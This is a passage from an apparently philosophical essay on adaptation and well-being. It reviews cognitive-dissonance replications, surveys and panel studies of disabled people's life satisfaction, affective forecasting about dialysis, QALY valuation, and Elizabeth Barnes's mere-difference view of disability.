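The experiments on finality and speed limits largely avoid this problem because researchers randomly assigned people to face a final choice or a law that was certain to take effect. But the experiments were small, and replications of other dissonance research give reason to be cautious about their results.

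### A large replication

In induced-compliance experiments, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose. Some are reminded that they are free to refuse, and others are just told to write. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will move further towards the essay's position, because they can't tell themselves that they had to write it. Croyle and Cooper tested this in 1983 on students who opposed a campus alcohol ban. They found a very large effect (d = 2.40), but with only ten students in each group.

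Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with some improvements in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 people. Reminding people that they were free to refuse to write an essay against their own view made no significant difference to their attitudes. But with or without the reminder, people who wrote the essay ended up less opposed to the position they had argued for than people who wrote about something neutral.

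Critics replied that the people who were simply told to write still felt moderately free, perhaps because modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that people in the same condition in nine earlier studies felt even freer, yet researchers took those results as support for the theory. They also list the earlier experiments, many of which had only 10 to 20 people per group. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a plan to reanalyse the replication data to test whether the effect depends on culture or on how people define themselves.

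This failure only slightly weakens the idea of sour grapes, because it casts doubt on a prediction about people who act freely, and the fox never chose to go without grapes. The result that did hold up may be more useful here. People who have to think of arguments for a position may persuade themselves, whether or not they feel any dissonance. Similarly, someone who has to live with a situation has a reason to look for good things in it, and may find some.

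### From posters to lifetimes

The experiments show that being stuck with something can by itself make people like it more, although fifteen minutes with a poster is very different from fifty years without a school. The two groups in the poster study had the same time to learn about their posters and differed only in whether they could swap them. This effect is hard to establish from life stories, because people usually learn about a situation while they are stuck in it.

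The people who couldn't swap their posters weren't necessarily wrong about them. Gilbert and Ebert describe the owner of a cramped sports car who enjoys feeling like an astronaut, while a buyer who can still return the car keeps noticing how small it is. Both are attending selectively, and the experiment doesn't show which of them sees the car more accurately. We could call the owner's enjoyment a distortion only if we assumed that people judge a thing best when they are thinking about returning it.

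The effects are also small and fall far short of complete adaptation. A rise of less than one place in a person's ranking may decide between two posters they like about equally, but it would not make a hated poster a favourite. If adaptation in real life were this weak, a strong preference would still be good evidence of what suits a person.

The effect might be stronger in real life. It was larger in people with more at stake, such as frequent drivers, and most people have far more at stake in losing their legs than in a speed limit. Small changes might also add up over the years, although the gap between Gilbert and Ebert's two groups did not grow noticeably between the third day and the eleventh. On the other hand, Laurin and colleagues expect that some restrictions would be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, such as a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages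 from now on. We therefore can't tell from experiments with posters whether the effect would be stronger or weaker in people living in poverty.

The experiments also resemble the paralysed woman's case more than the labourer's. Nearly everyone in them lost, or expected to lose, something they already had or could have had, as she did. An experiment that begins by offering people a choice of two posters cannot reproduce how the labourer came to have no wish to read. The closest test of the woman's case would compare people whose injuries are permanent with people who still expect to recover, and researchers have made such comparisons with patients.

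## How disabled people rate their lives: surveys and long-term studies

Researchers can't randomly assign people to become paralyzed. Instead, they can ask disabled people how their lives are going, or survey a large group every year, including people who become disabled during the study.

For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was excellent or good. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outsiders think such lives must be undesirable. The International Encyclopaedia of Ethics entry *Disability and Well-Being* gives another example, from 1978. On a scale from 0 to 1, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.52, which is well below the maximum but higher than the 0.32 that the general public gave life on dialysis.

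Many of the people with serious disabilities whom Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed thought their lives were good. Interviewees tended to explain their ratings, good or poor, by how well they had balanced body, mind and spirit and by their relationships with others. But the 153 interviewees may not be typical of disabled people in general, and a single interview can't show whether someone's satisfaction fell and recovered or never fell at all.

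Albrecht and Devlieger compared the 54.3% figure with the 80–85% of people without disabilities who say they are satisfied or very satisfied with their lives. The two questions are different, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a gap of about 25 points, so the figure doesn't show that disabled people are as satisfied as everyone else.

### Good lives, lower averages

Disability scholars have often cited such studies as evidence that disabled people rate their lives about as highly as other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) says the studies don't support this, and relies on a review by the philosopher Avram Hiller. In *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* (2023), Hiller found that most disabled people in wealthy countries report good lives, but their average ratings are clearly lower than other people's.

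In a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, 29 people with spinal cord injuries rated their happiness at 2.96 out of 5 about a year after the injury, and remembered it as 4.41 before. People often cite the study as evidence that accident victims return to their old level of happiness, but it hardly supports that claim, even if the participants remembered their earlier lives as happier than they were.

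A large survey by Mehnert and colleagues in 1990 shows both halves of Hiller's conclusion. More than two-thirds of the disabled people in it were satisfied with their lives, but they were over four times as likely to be dissatisfied as people without disabilities. Satisfaction also depended on severity:

| Severity of disability | Very or somewhat satisfied with life |
|---|---|
| Slight | 86% |
| Moderate | 80% |
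| Somewhat severe | 61% |
| Very severe | 49% |

In New Zealand's official 2023 survey, 68% of disabled adults rated their satisfaction at 7 or more out of 10, according to Whaikaha's *Many disabled people doing well*.

The pattern in Mehnert's survey is evidence that people do not adapt completely to their circumstances, as is the gap in satisfaction between rich and poor people. We can therefore learn something about disabled people's lives from their answers.

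Ratings also vary by condition. Hiller lists studies in which people with traumatic brain injuries were much less satisfied than other people, and in which people with Parkinson's disease, rheumatoid arthritis or spinal cord injuries also had a lower quality of life. But adults with spina bifida were as satisfied as other people, and in one study so were adults with cerebral palsy. Both conditions are present from birth or early childhood.

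Like the labourer, and unlike the paralysed woman, someone born with spina bifida has never had what they lack. Perhaps a life built around a certain kind of body from the start tends to go well, or perhaps people don't miss what they have never known. But people can say how satisfied they are without knowing what walking is like. Their lack of experience is a reason to doubt how they compare their lives with being able to walk, but a much weaker reason to doubt how they rate the lives they have.

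The reasons for the lower averages are harder to establish. Hiller describes a British study in which social differences accounted for 73% of the gap in well-being. Hiller also describes a survey of 21 European countries in which the size of the gap varied considerably. Even in Finland, where disabled people did best, their emotional well-being was about half a standard deviation below the average, equivalent to moving from the middle of the population to about the 31st percentile. Low vitality explained more of the European gap than work or social contacts did. Hiller concludes that better treatment by society would remove much of the difference but probably not all, because pain and lost sleep also lower well-being.

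Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the disability paradox*, put more weight on circumstances. In a Swiss survey of 18,760 people, they found that impairment was linked to how healthy people felt only indirectly, through circumstances such as social support and paid work, and through limits on everyday activities. This is less striking than it sounds because their list of impairments included tiredness, poor sleep and obesity, so about 70% of the population had at least one. They also counted difficulty walking as a limit on activity, which leaves much of what paralysis does to a person outside their definition of impairment.

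### Following people through the onset of disability

A one-time survey mixes people who became disabled last month with people who have had decades to get used to it. Panel surveys, like the German one used to study poverty, follow the same people over time and can separate the two groups.

The psychologist Richard Lucas published the best-known study of this kind in 2007, using that German panel and a British one. The German panel included 679 people who became disabled, with an average of about seven years of answers both before and after they did. The British panel had 272. Satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the group, and then recovered little. Lost work and income explained only a small part of the decline. Hiller reports that after allowing for both, disabled people were still half a standard deviation below their own earlier level.

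Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used the same panels and found considerable recovery. Their main analysis covers British people who were too disabled to work, 61 of whom rated their life satisfaction from 1 to 7 for at least five consecutive years. Average satisfaction was about 4.8 in each of the two years before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began, and 4.1 two years later. About a third of the loss had disappeared, though with so few people this is a rough estimate.

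For a better estimate, they fitted an equation to the whole panel:

effect on satisfaction = a × D + b × P + c × D × P

D is 1 if a person is disabled now and 0 if not, and P is the fraction of the previous three years that the person spent disabled. Someone newly disabled has P = 0, so the effect is a. After three years P = 1, and the effect is a + b + c. For people who couldn't manage at least one basic activity, such as dressing or climbing stairs, the result was

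a = −0.600, and a + b + c = −0.600 − 0.055 + 0.249 = −0.406.

The loss had shrunk by about 32%. For people who could still do all these things, it shrank by about half, from 0.407 to 0.196.

These figures come from a fixed-effects model, which uses only changes in each person's own answers. When Oswald and Powdthavee fitted a random-effects model, which also uses differences between people, they found no recovery. The loss for the more severely disabled group was 0.959 points at first and 1.057 after three years. One likely reason is that people who became disabled were less satisfied beforehand, at about 4.8 compared with 5.28 for people who were not disabled. In a model that compares different people, some of this earlier dissatisfaction can appear as a lasting effect of disability.

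Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that Lucas found so little recovery because his method was closer to random effects, but they admit they can't be sure. This may not be the whole explanation, since Lucas also compared people with their own earlier ratings. Oswald and Powdthavee's own estimate of recovery in life satisfaction after severe disability is not very stable either, rising from about 32% to 64% when they used only people who had stayed in the panel throughout.

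Results also depend on whom researchers count as disabled. Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez used the German panel too, and found that people were not significantly less satisfied five years after becoming disabled than three years before. But Hiller points out that 63% of Pagán-Rodríguez's sample counted as disabled only because they had reported poor health two years in a row, and that people stayed in the sample even if they got better. Some of them had probably recovered from an illness rather than adapted to it.

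An Australian study suggests that this is a serious problem. Hashmi, Keating and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, followed 3,724 people who reported a disability in 2011 for up to ten years. When people reported a single disabling condition, there was a 25% chance that they would report none the next year. The researchers sorted people by how their health-related quality of life changed:

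| Course over the following years | Share of people |
|---|---|
| High throughout | 33.0% |
| Moderate and improving | 18.9% |
| Moderate and deteriorating | 11.6% |
| Low throughout | 36.5% |

An average would hide most of this variation. But the study began with people who were already disabled, so it can't show how much their quality of life had fallen or recovered since they became disabled. Its quality-of-life scores were also based on answers about matters such as pain, energy and physical functioning, so a paralysed person who loved her life would still lose points for being unable to walk. People in the improving group tended to report fewer disabilities over time, so some of their improvement may have been better health.

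Personality may explain some of the differences in how people adapt to disability. In *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011), a study of 307 people who became disabled, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives after four years than moderately disagreeable people. The researchers measured personality before the disability began, so the disability can't have caused the difference in personality.

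Despite their disagreements, the studies that included only people who remained disabled mostly found that life satisfaction fell substantially, then recovered partly or not at all. The paralysed woman could be among those who recovered fully, but we wouldn't expect her satisfaction from the average result.

### An extreme case

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, invited 168 members of a French association for people with the condition to take part. Ninety-one (54%) replied, and 65 of them gave usable answers about their quality of life, with 47 saying they were happy and 18 unhappy. Those who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy.

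In the survey, 72% of the people with locked-in syndrome who gave usable answers were happy, but these 47 people were only 28% of those invited. If everyone who gave no usable answer was unhappy, 28% of the association's members are happy, and if they were all happy, the figure is 89%. Unhappy people may be less willing to fill in a long questionnaire, especially one they need help to answer. They may also die sooner, which would make happiness more common among people who had lived with the condition for longer, even if nobody's feelings had changed. The survey does show that some people can be happy in a condition that many outsiders would consider worse than death.

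### What people do when they adapt

So far "adaptation" has meant only that ratings recover. Menzel and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, distinguish several processes that could produce the recovery. Jølstad (2023), in *Adaptation and illness severity*, lists eight of them, which might look like this in the paralysed woman's life:

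| Process | Example |
|---|---|
| Skill enhancement | She gets quick at moving between her chair and her car. |
| Activity adjustment | She gives up hiking and takes up swimming. |
| Substantive goal adjustment | She cares less about climbing mountains and more about teaching. |
| Altered conception of health | She comes to think of health as freedom from pain and infection. |
| Heightened stoicism | Setbacks that once ruined her week no longer bother her. |
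| Lowered expectations | She assumes that nobody will give her a good job, and stops minding. |
| Suppressed recognition of full health | She avoids remembering what walking was like. |
| Cognitive denial of dysfunction | She insists that she can do everything she did before. |

New skills are the clearest case of learning. If she can now get to work by herself, her life has improved, and a higher rating is accurate. New activities are similar if she has tried swimming and found she loves it. A change of goals could be either learning or settling. She may have discovered what is good about teaching by doing it, or she may have chosen it as the least bad option left and exaggerated its merits afterwards.

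Denial and suppressed recognition look like settling because both depend on losing sight of something true. Lowered expectations often look like settling too, and resemble the small mercies Sen described. According to Jølstad, these are the three processes that Menzel and colleagues would most clearly exclude when deciding how to allocate healthcare. But a lower expectation can also be correct. If the woman no longer expects to walk, she has understood her injury. She may be equally right not to expect a job if local employers turn away wheelchair users, but her low expectations are no reason to let employers keep doing so.

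Stoicism and a new idea of health are harder to classify. Stoicism may be character planning if she works at it deliberately. She can become stoical without learning anything about her new life or deceiving herself about it. Her new idea of health might be wiser than the old one, or it might just redefine health so that her condition no longer counts as a problem.

Jølstad objects to discounting even the less admirable processes, such as denial, because they all reduce suffering. Someone who feels better through denial really does feel better, and ignoring this would mean treating her as no better off than a miserable person in the same condition. This is a good point about her well-being, but denial can also make her rating a less reliable guide to what she is missing.

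Some conditions resist all eight processes, so people evidently can't make themselves content with every circumstance. Chronic pain and depression have lasting effects on well-being, perhaps because, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggests, they keep people from turning their attention elsewhere. Patients with depression rate their condition as worse than the general public does, the reverse of the disability paradox.

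Interviews give some idea of how these processes combine in practice. Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, interviewed 28 people four to six months after a stroke. Eight had significant disabilities but called their health good or excellent. One was proud of a new skill, getting in and out of the bath alone. Others said they had accepted their limits or had come to appreciate other people more. But several were cheerful partly because they expected to recover. This was more hope than adaptation, and if that hope was mistaken, their ratings might later fall. The interviewees were also rating their health rather than their lives as a whole.

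People can also change their minds simply because their situation has changed. *A Matter of Taste?* (Pols and Limburg, 2015) describes a study of Dutch patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, who were considering or already using a feeding tube. Patients tended to put off the decision for as long as they could, and at first saw the tube as a sign of decline. Later it could come as a relief, because swallowing had become exhausting and they were afraid of choking. Patients who came to welcome the tube may have learned what it was like, but living without one had also become much harder. Someone may therefore be right that they would hate a feeding tube today, even if they are also right to want one in two years.

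Menzel and colleagues conclude that health services should not rely only on patients' ratings or only on ratings from people imagining an illness. If health services are to go by the public's values, the public must first understand how patients rate their own lives and how adaptation affects those ratings.

### When the scale changes

As with poverty, ratings might also rise only because people start using the scale differently, which researchers call response shift. They may change their standard for a good score, the weight they give to different parts of life, or what they mean by "quality of life".

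Suppose we could measure how good the woman's life feels to her on a fixed scale from 0 to 100. Call this q, and let m be the level that she would call a 10. Her rating is then

rating = 10 × q ÷ m.

Suppose a woman rates her life out of 10, in proportion to the quality of life she would call a perfect 10. Before her injury, her quality of life is 80 and her standard for a 10 is 100, so she answers 8. Soon afterwards her quality of life falls to 50 and she answers 5. Five years later she answers 7, and the survey records a recovery that could have happened in two ways. Her quality of life may have risen to 70 while her standard stayed at 100, or it may still be 50 while her standard has fallen to about 71, since 10 × 50 ÷ 71 is also about 7.

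One way to tell these apart is to ask her now how she would rate the months just after the injury. If she says 5, as she did then, her standard has probably stayed the same and her life has improved. If she says 7, the change may be only in how she uses the scale. This test depends on her remembering accurately how she felt.

Oswald and Powdthavee argue that people with long-standing disabilities can't have fundamentally changed how they use the scale, because their ratings remain lower than before. But the lower ratings rule out only a complete shift. If q stayed at 50 and m fell to 85, the woman would answer 5.9. She would seem to have partly recovered, although her life felt no better. Oswald and Powdthavee also found that people's scores partly recovered on a questionnaire about psychological distress. But many of its questions ask whether people feel worse than usual, and what is usual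 for them changes after several years of disability.

Better evidence comes from measures that leave less room for a shifting standard. Riis and colleagues (2005), cited by Oswald and Powdthavee, recorded dialysis patients' moods throughout the day and found little sign that the patients were less happy than healthy people. Patients still had to decide what counted as a good mood, but they didn't have to judge their whole lives against an ideal. In the locked-in survey, the scale ran from the worst period of each person's life to the best period before the condition. Most of those who answered gave positive scores, even though using the scale meant recalling what they had lost.

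These results make it unlikely that response shift explains the whole disability paradox, but we can't tell from them how much of it response shift explains. The amount may also vary by condition and by the question asked.

Response shift is less of a problem for the paralysed woman's answer. She says she would not trade her life for her old one, and a change in what she means by 7 can't explain that, because she isn't using a scale. Satisfaction surveys don't measure whether people would make such a trade. Someone may rate her life at 8 and still want a cure, or rate it at 5 and refuse one.

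## Why outsiders mispredict lives they have not lived

The disability paradox is a gap between disabled people's ratings of their own lives and outsiders' guesses about those lives. Denial or a shifting scale might inflate disabled people's ratings, but outsiders' guesses might also be too low. Psychologists call it affective forecasting when people predict how they would feel in circumstances they have not lived in. They have often found that people overestimate how much an event will change their happiness, an error they call the impact bias.

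### What people leave out

Someone who tries to imagine being paralysed will probably think about stairs, wheelchairs and hospitals. She is less likely to think about the radio, her sister's phone calls or a dull afternoon at work, which would go on much as before. This is the focusing illusion, in which people give too much weight to what would change and too little to what would stay the same. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) report that people can partly correct for it by thinking about what else will be happening in their lives. Football fans who did this made more moderate predictions about how a win or a loss would affect their happiness.

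People also underestimate how well they will adapt. According to Wilson and Gilbert, people first attend and react to a new and puzzling event, then explain it to themselves and get used to it. When they make predictions, they don't realise how readily they will make sense of the event.

Outsiders may also imagine the wrong period. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out that people who read a description of blindness may respond to the thought of going blind rather than of having been blind for years. With paralysis, the accident and the first months at home are easier to picture than the fifth year. A professor who tries to imagine the labourer's illiteracy may make a similar mistake by imagining the loss of her books, although he never had any.

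### Moods on dialysis

*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005), which recorded dialysis patients' moods through the day, also tested how well healthy people could predict them. The researchers recruited 49 people with kidney failure, most of whom needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours, three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, usually about every ninety minutes, and asked them to rate their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

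Everyone also estimated how much of a typical week they spent in each mood. They then read a description of life on dialysis and made the same estimate for that life. The patients also estimated their moods for a life in which they had never had kidney disease.

| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimated for a typical week, beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
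| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected their mood on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, but the patients' average mood was pleasant. The difference between the two groups' measured moods was not statistically significant. These results are compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.3 points, but the healthy people's estimates implied a gap of more than 1 point.

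At the end of the week, the patients remembered an average mood of 0.70, the same as the computers had recorded, so they weren't exaggerating. Healthy people remembered their week as worse than it was (0.60 instead of 0.83), so a general tendency to underestimate moods may explain a little of their pessimism about dialysis.

The patients made a different mistake, which was to overestimate how happy they would have been if they had never been ill. They guessed that their mood would have averaged 1.16, well above the actual mood of healthy people. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been imagining the joy of becoming healthy rather than an ordinary week of good health. This is the opposite of sour grapes, since the patients overrated what they couldn't have and were in a good mood anyway.

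Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part in the study, although most of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire and rated their typical mood about the same (0.74). The healthy people only approximate what the patients would have been like without kidney disease. Response shift could also have affected the mood ratings, but Loewenstein, Smith and colleagues tested for it in people with lung disease or diabetes and ruled it out. A more basic limit is that the computers measured only mood. As Riis and colleagues acknowledge, people also care about meaning, achievement and identity, and a healthy person may dread dialysis because of what it would do to her plans.

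### Trying to correct the forecast

If the focusing illusion explains why people are so pessimistic about disability, the exercise that helped football fans should help here too. Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to think about the many parts of life that a disability would not affect, but this didn't raise their estimates of how good life with the disability would be. Riis and colleagues cite some of this work as evidence against the focusing illusion as an explanation for the gap. Ubel's group also asked people to think about adaptation, including how their feelings about past misfortunes had changed over time and how their feelings about a disability might change. People who did this gave higher estimates.

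People seem to know that they adapt to hardship, but not to consider this when they imagine being disabled. Higher estimates of quality of life aren't always more accurate, though. The public already rates depression as less bad than patients do, so encouraging people to think about adapting to it would probably make their estimates less accurate.

People who have just become disabled can make the opposite error and expect more improvement than they get. Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *After Adversity Strikes*, surveyed people about six weeks after an amputation and again about three months later. In the first survey, the 32 people who answered these questions had an average well-being of 56.2 and expected it to rise to 63.4, but in the second it was 56.1. They also expected their general health to improve, but it seemed to get slightly worse. They may have done most of their adapting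 before the first survey and assumed that the improvement would continue, or they may have overlooked the other illnesses that often accompany an amputation.

Peeters and colleagues also followed people who had just had a colostomy, an operation that makes an opening in the abdomen for the bowel to empty into a bag. Patients expected their well-being to rise by about ten points over the first month, but their ratings rose by only about four. Looking back, though, they remembered a rise of about nine. Their memories may have followed their expectations. Or they may really have improved by nine points but become stricter about what counted as a good score, which would hide some of the improvement. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* raises this second possibility and warns that it would prevent any conclusion about whether patients foresee their own adaptation.

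### A dispute about the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that the usual experiments exaggerate how badly people predict their feelings. Researchers typically ask people to imagine an event, such as an election defeat, and predict how happy they will feel in general some days later. After the event, the researchers ask people how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Because people have just imagined the event when they make their prediction, they may think they are being asked how they will feel when they think about it.

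Before the American presidential election of 2008, 394 students predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. After he won, some of them reported how happy they were in general. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, had made the usual error and were much happier than they had predicted. Other students reported how happy they were about the result, and they had predicted well. McCain's supporters were about as unhappy with it as they had expected, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had expected.

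In a separate study, the researchers asked 99 students to predict their happiness "in general" after an election, then asked how they had understood the question. At least three-quarters took it to mean how they would feel about the result. When the researchers clarified the question in a study of exam grades, students made less extreme predictions.

Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 studies. People overestimated how strongly they would feel by about 0.8 standard deviations when researchers waited after an event and then asked how they felt in general. The average error was about 0 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers asked how people felt about the event or asked immediately after it.

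Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this review had left out studies that contradicted it, misclassified others, and combined conditions meant to have opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, answered that the type of question still made a clear difference after they removed the disputed conditions, though the average error for delayed questions about the event rose from 0.37 to 0.53. For immediate questions, Wilson and Gilbert put the error at 0.35 or 0.50, while Levine's team had found none. People therefore seem to predict their feelings about an event better than their feelings in general, but it is less certain that they predict them accurately. Both sides agree that people overestimate how much events will affect their general happiness.

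That agreement covers most of what matters for disability, since an outsider who calls paralysis a disaster is usually making a claim about a person's whole life. The dialysis study is also less open to this criticism than most. Its participants estimated what percentage of a typical week they would spend in each mood, which is hard to read as a question about only the moments when they would be thinking about their kidneys.

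Levine's distinction suggests that outsiders' predictions may be partly right. The paralysed woman may still be miserable whenever she thinks about hiking. A friend who predicted this would be right about those moments, and wrong only if he assumed she spends her days thinking about hiking.

### Trading years for health

Health services have to compare treatments for very different diseases, so they need numbers for how bad each condition is. One way to get them is the time trade-off, the method used in the Indian study, where people weighed ten years with a condition against a shorter life in full health. Someone who would give up 2 of the 10 years values the condition at 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8. Full health has a value of 1, and a condition that someone considers no better than death has a value of 0. Multiplying the value by a number of years gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, so ten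 years with a condition valued at 0.8 are worth 8 QALYs.

Researchers can put the question to people who have the condition or to members of the public who imagine having it. Peeters, Ranchor and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?*, note that patients tend to give higher values. To see why this matters, suppose that patients value a condition at 0.8 and the public values it at 0.5:

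| Treatment | QALYs gained, using patients' value | QALYs gained, using the public's value |
|---|---|---|
| Cures the condition for ten years | 2 | 5 |
| Saves the life of someone who has the condition, for ten years | 8 | 5 |

Using patients' rating of life with a condition makes a cure look less worthwhile, but makes saving the lives of people with the condition look more worthwhile. Using the public's rating does the reverse. Writers on health policy call this the QALY trap. A disabled person may want doctors to value her life as highly as anyone else's and also want research into a cure, but no single rating supports both.

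Patients don't always give higher values than the public does. The pattern reverses for depression, and people in severe pain rate a description of mild chronic pain as worse than people without pain do. The Indian study found a similar reversal among people with ailments. Jølstad argues that depression and chronic pain are probably more severe than the public thinks because they are so hard to adapt to. A health service that switched to patients' values might therefore give these conditions higher priority.

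In a time trade-off, a patient compares her life with full health, so her answer also isn't a direct report of how her life is going. The dialysis patients overestimated how happy they would have been without their disease. If they made the same mistake in a time trade-off, they would give up too many years for full health, and even the value they gave to life on dialysis would be too low. Other patients, however bad they feel, may give up no years because they want to see their children grow up.

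### Whose values health agencies use

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Under its 2022 manual, patients describe their own health, usually on a standard questionnaire about matters such as mobility and pain, and a representative sample of the public determines how much each description is worth. The usual argument for this is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. In its 2017 guidelines, Sweden's agency for pharmaceutical benefits instead preferred values from people who have the condition.

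The fact that taxpayers pay for care is a good reason to let the public decide how much to spend on different kinds of benefit. It is a weaker reason to rely on the public's guesses about what a condition is like, since taxpayers presumably want to spend their money on real suffering. The public might still set priorities after learning how patients rate their lives, as Menzel and colleagues recommend.

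Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, consider basing decisions on measurements of how people feel as they live, rather than on either group's preferences, because people make systematic errors when they forecast their feelings. This would also avoid the dialysis patients' mistake about health. But judging by the dialysis results, such measurements would show little or no loss from kidney failure, and a patient who had to give up the work she loved might reasonably say that they left out what she lost.

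Jølstad wants health services to take account of adaptation by patient group rather than by individual. A condition would count as less severe if most people adapt to it. A patient who had worked hard to come to terms with her illness would then have the same priority for treatment as someone with the same illness who hadn't.

### What an outsider's error proves

Healthy people are very wrong about dialysis, but their mistake doesn't show which of the patients' beliefs are right. The patients were right about their own moods and apparently wrong about how much happier they would have been without the disease. Researchers could tell because they measured the moods of both groups.

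If outsiders would call a life miserable whether or not it was, their opinion is no evidence either way. Sometimes the outsider's forecast is the only reason to doubt what the insider says. A doctor may think that nobody could be happy on dialysis, so patients who say they are happy must be fooling themselves. Once he learns how poor such forecasts are, he has no reason left to doubt the patients.

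Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, considers patients who show no response at the bedside but whose brain scans show they are conscious. Many people assume that such a life is not worth living. In one survey, 62% of healthcare professionals said they would not want to be kept alive in a minimally conscious state. Graham argues that people's intuitions about severe disability are so unreliable that anyone who says these patients would be better off dead has to prove it.

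Graham's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the grave and permanent harm of letting someone die by mistake. As Graham accepts, errors in predicting life on dialysis don't show that unresponsive patients are content. Asking them, when possible, gives much better evidence. One man whom doctors had presumed unconscious for twelve years answered questions by imagining different activities in a scanner. He indicated that he was not in pain and enjoyed watching hockey on television.

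Deprived people can be outsiders too. The labourer has never been able to read, so when he says he wouldn't enjoy it, he is making an affective forecast. He may be picturing the first few lessons, with a teacher half his age correcting him, rather than the years afterwards when he could read his own letters. We have as much reason to doubt this forecast as a healthy person's forecast of life on dialysis.

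The paralysed woman knows her present life from experience, but when she says she wouldn't trade it, she is comparing it with a life she no longer has. She could be wrong about that life, as the dialysis patients were about being healthy. If she makes the same mistake they did, she prefers her present life even though she overrates the one she lost.

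## The testimony of disabled people and the mere-difference view

The paralysed woman says she would not trade her life for the one she lost. Some disabled people go further and say disability does not make people worse off. Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who was slowly going blind, concluded that a blind life is different from a sighted one but not lesser. The artist Mary Duffy, who was born without arms, felt her body was as it was supposed to be. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled, quotes both women in *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009). She has since become the best-known defender of their view and of disabled people's authority to hold it.

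### What the two views claim

According to the mere-difference view, disability makes people different but does not by itself make them worse off. Barnes defends this view only for physical disabilities, including blindness and deafness, and takes no position on intellectual ones. The view concerns the effects disability would have in a society without ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people and arrangements that unjustly exclude them. It is therefore compatible with the fact that disabled people are now more likely to be poor, unemployed and isolated.

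The harm view, which Barnes calls the bad-difference view, says that disability makes people worse off and would do so even without ableism.

The mere-difference view is less extreme than critics often assume. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) points out that nobody thinks disability is entirely harmless. She doesn't blame society for every drawback either, since her own limited mobility would put her at a disadvantage in running and lifting however well other people treated her. But she denies that such disadvantages reliably add up to a worse life. The swimmer Michael Phelps has far more physical ability than most of us, and we don't conclude that he must be better off.

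In the 2009 paper, Barnes explains this by distinguishing local from overall quality of life. Local quality of life is how well someone is doing in one respect, and overall quality of life is how well they are doing all things considered. Being gay makes life harder in several respects, but many gay people say they are better off overall for being gay. Atkinson likewise found that she got more from her other senses as she lost her sight. Barnes thinks people mistakenly infer that disability makes life worse overall from the truth that it makes life harder.

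This shows that the conclusion doesn't follow, but it could still be true. Someone who holds the harm view can accept Barnes's distinction and say that the gains from disability usually don't make up for the losses. In *What Is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, Crawley (2022) argues that the most sensible version of the harm view is that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one, even in a society without ableism. This version doesn't require disability to be bad in itself, as pain may be, or to make everyone worse off, and it allows that most disabled people may have very good lives.

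Crawley objects that Barnes argues mainly against the claim that disability makes people worse off intrinsically or automatically, so a reader could accept her arguments and still hold the weaker version of that claim. This is a fair criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some prominent critics of the harm view are willing to concede the weaker version and question only how much it matters.

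### Barnes's case against the discount

Someone who holds the harm view has to explain why so many disabled people seem to disagree. The obvious explanation is that their preferences have adapted to their circumstances. Barnes criticised this explanation in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and again in her book *The Minority Body* (2016).

Her first objection is that Nussbaum's content test is circular here. To apply it to a blind woman who likes being blind, we must already have decided that people are worse off without sight, but her testimony was supposed to help us decide whether they are.

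A formation test avoids this problem because a doubter doesn't have to assume that blindness is bad to argue that people come to like whatever they can't change. Barnes replies that the same reasoning would discredit people we believe. In 1955 a psychiatrist could have told a happy gay man that he had merely adapted to something he couldn't change. If we now think the gay man was right about his own life, we need some reason to treat the blind woman differently. According to the encyclopedia, the same standard should also apply to people who have moved to another country, married or had a child. These events also change what people want, and many are hard to undo.

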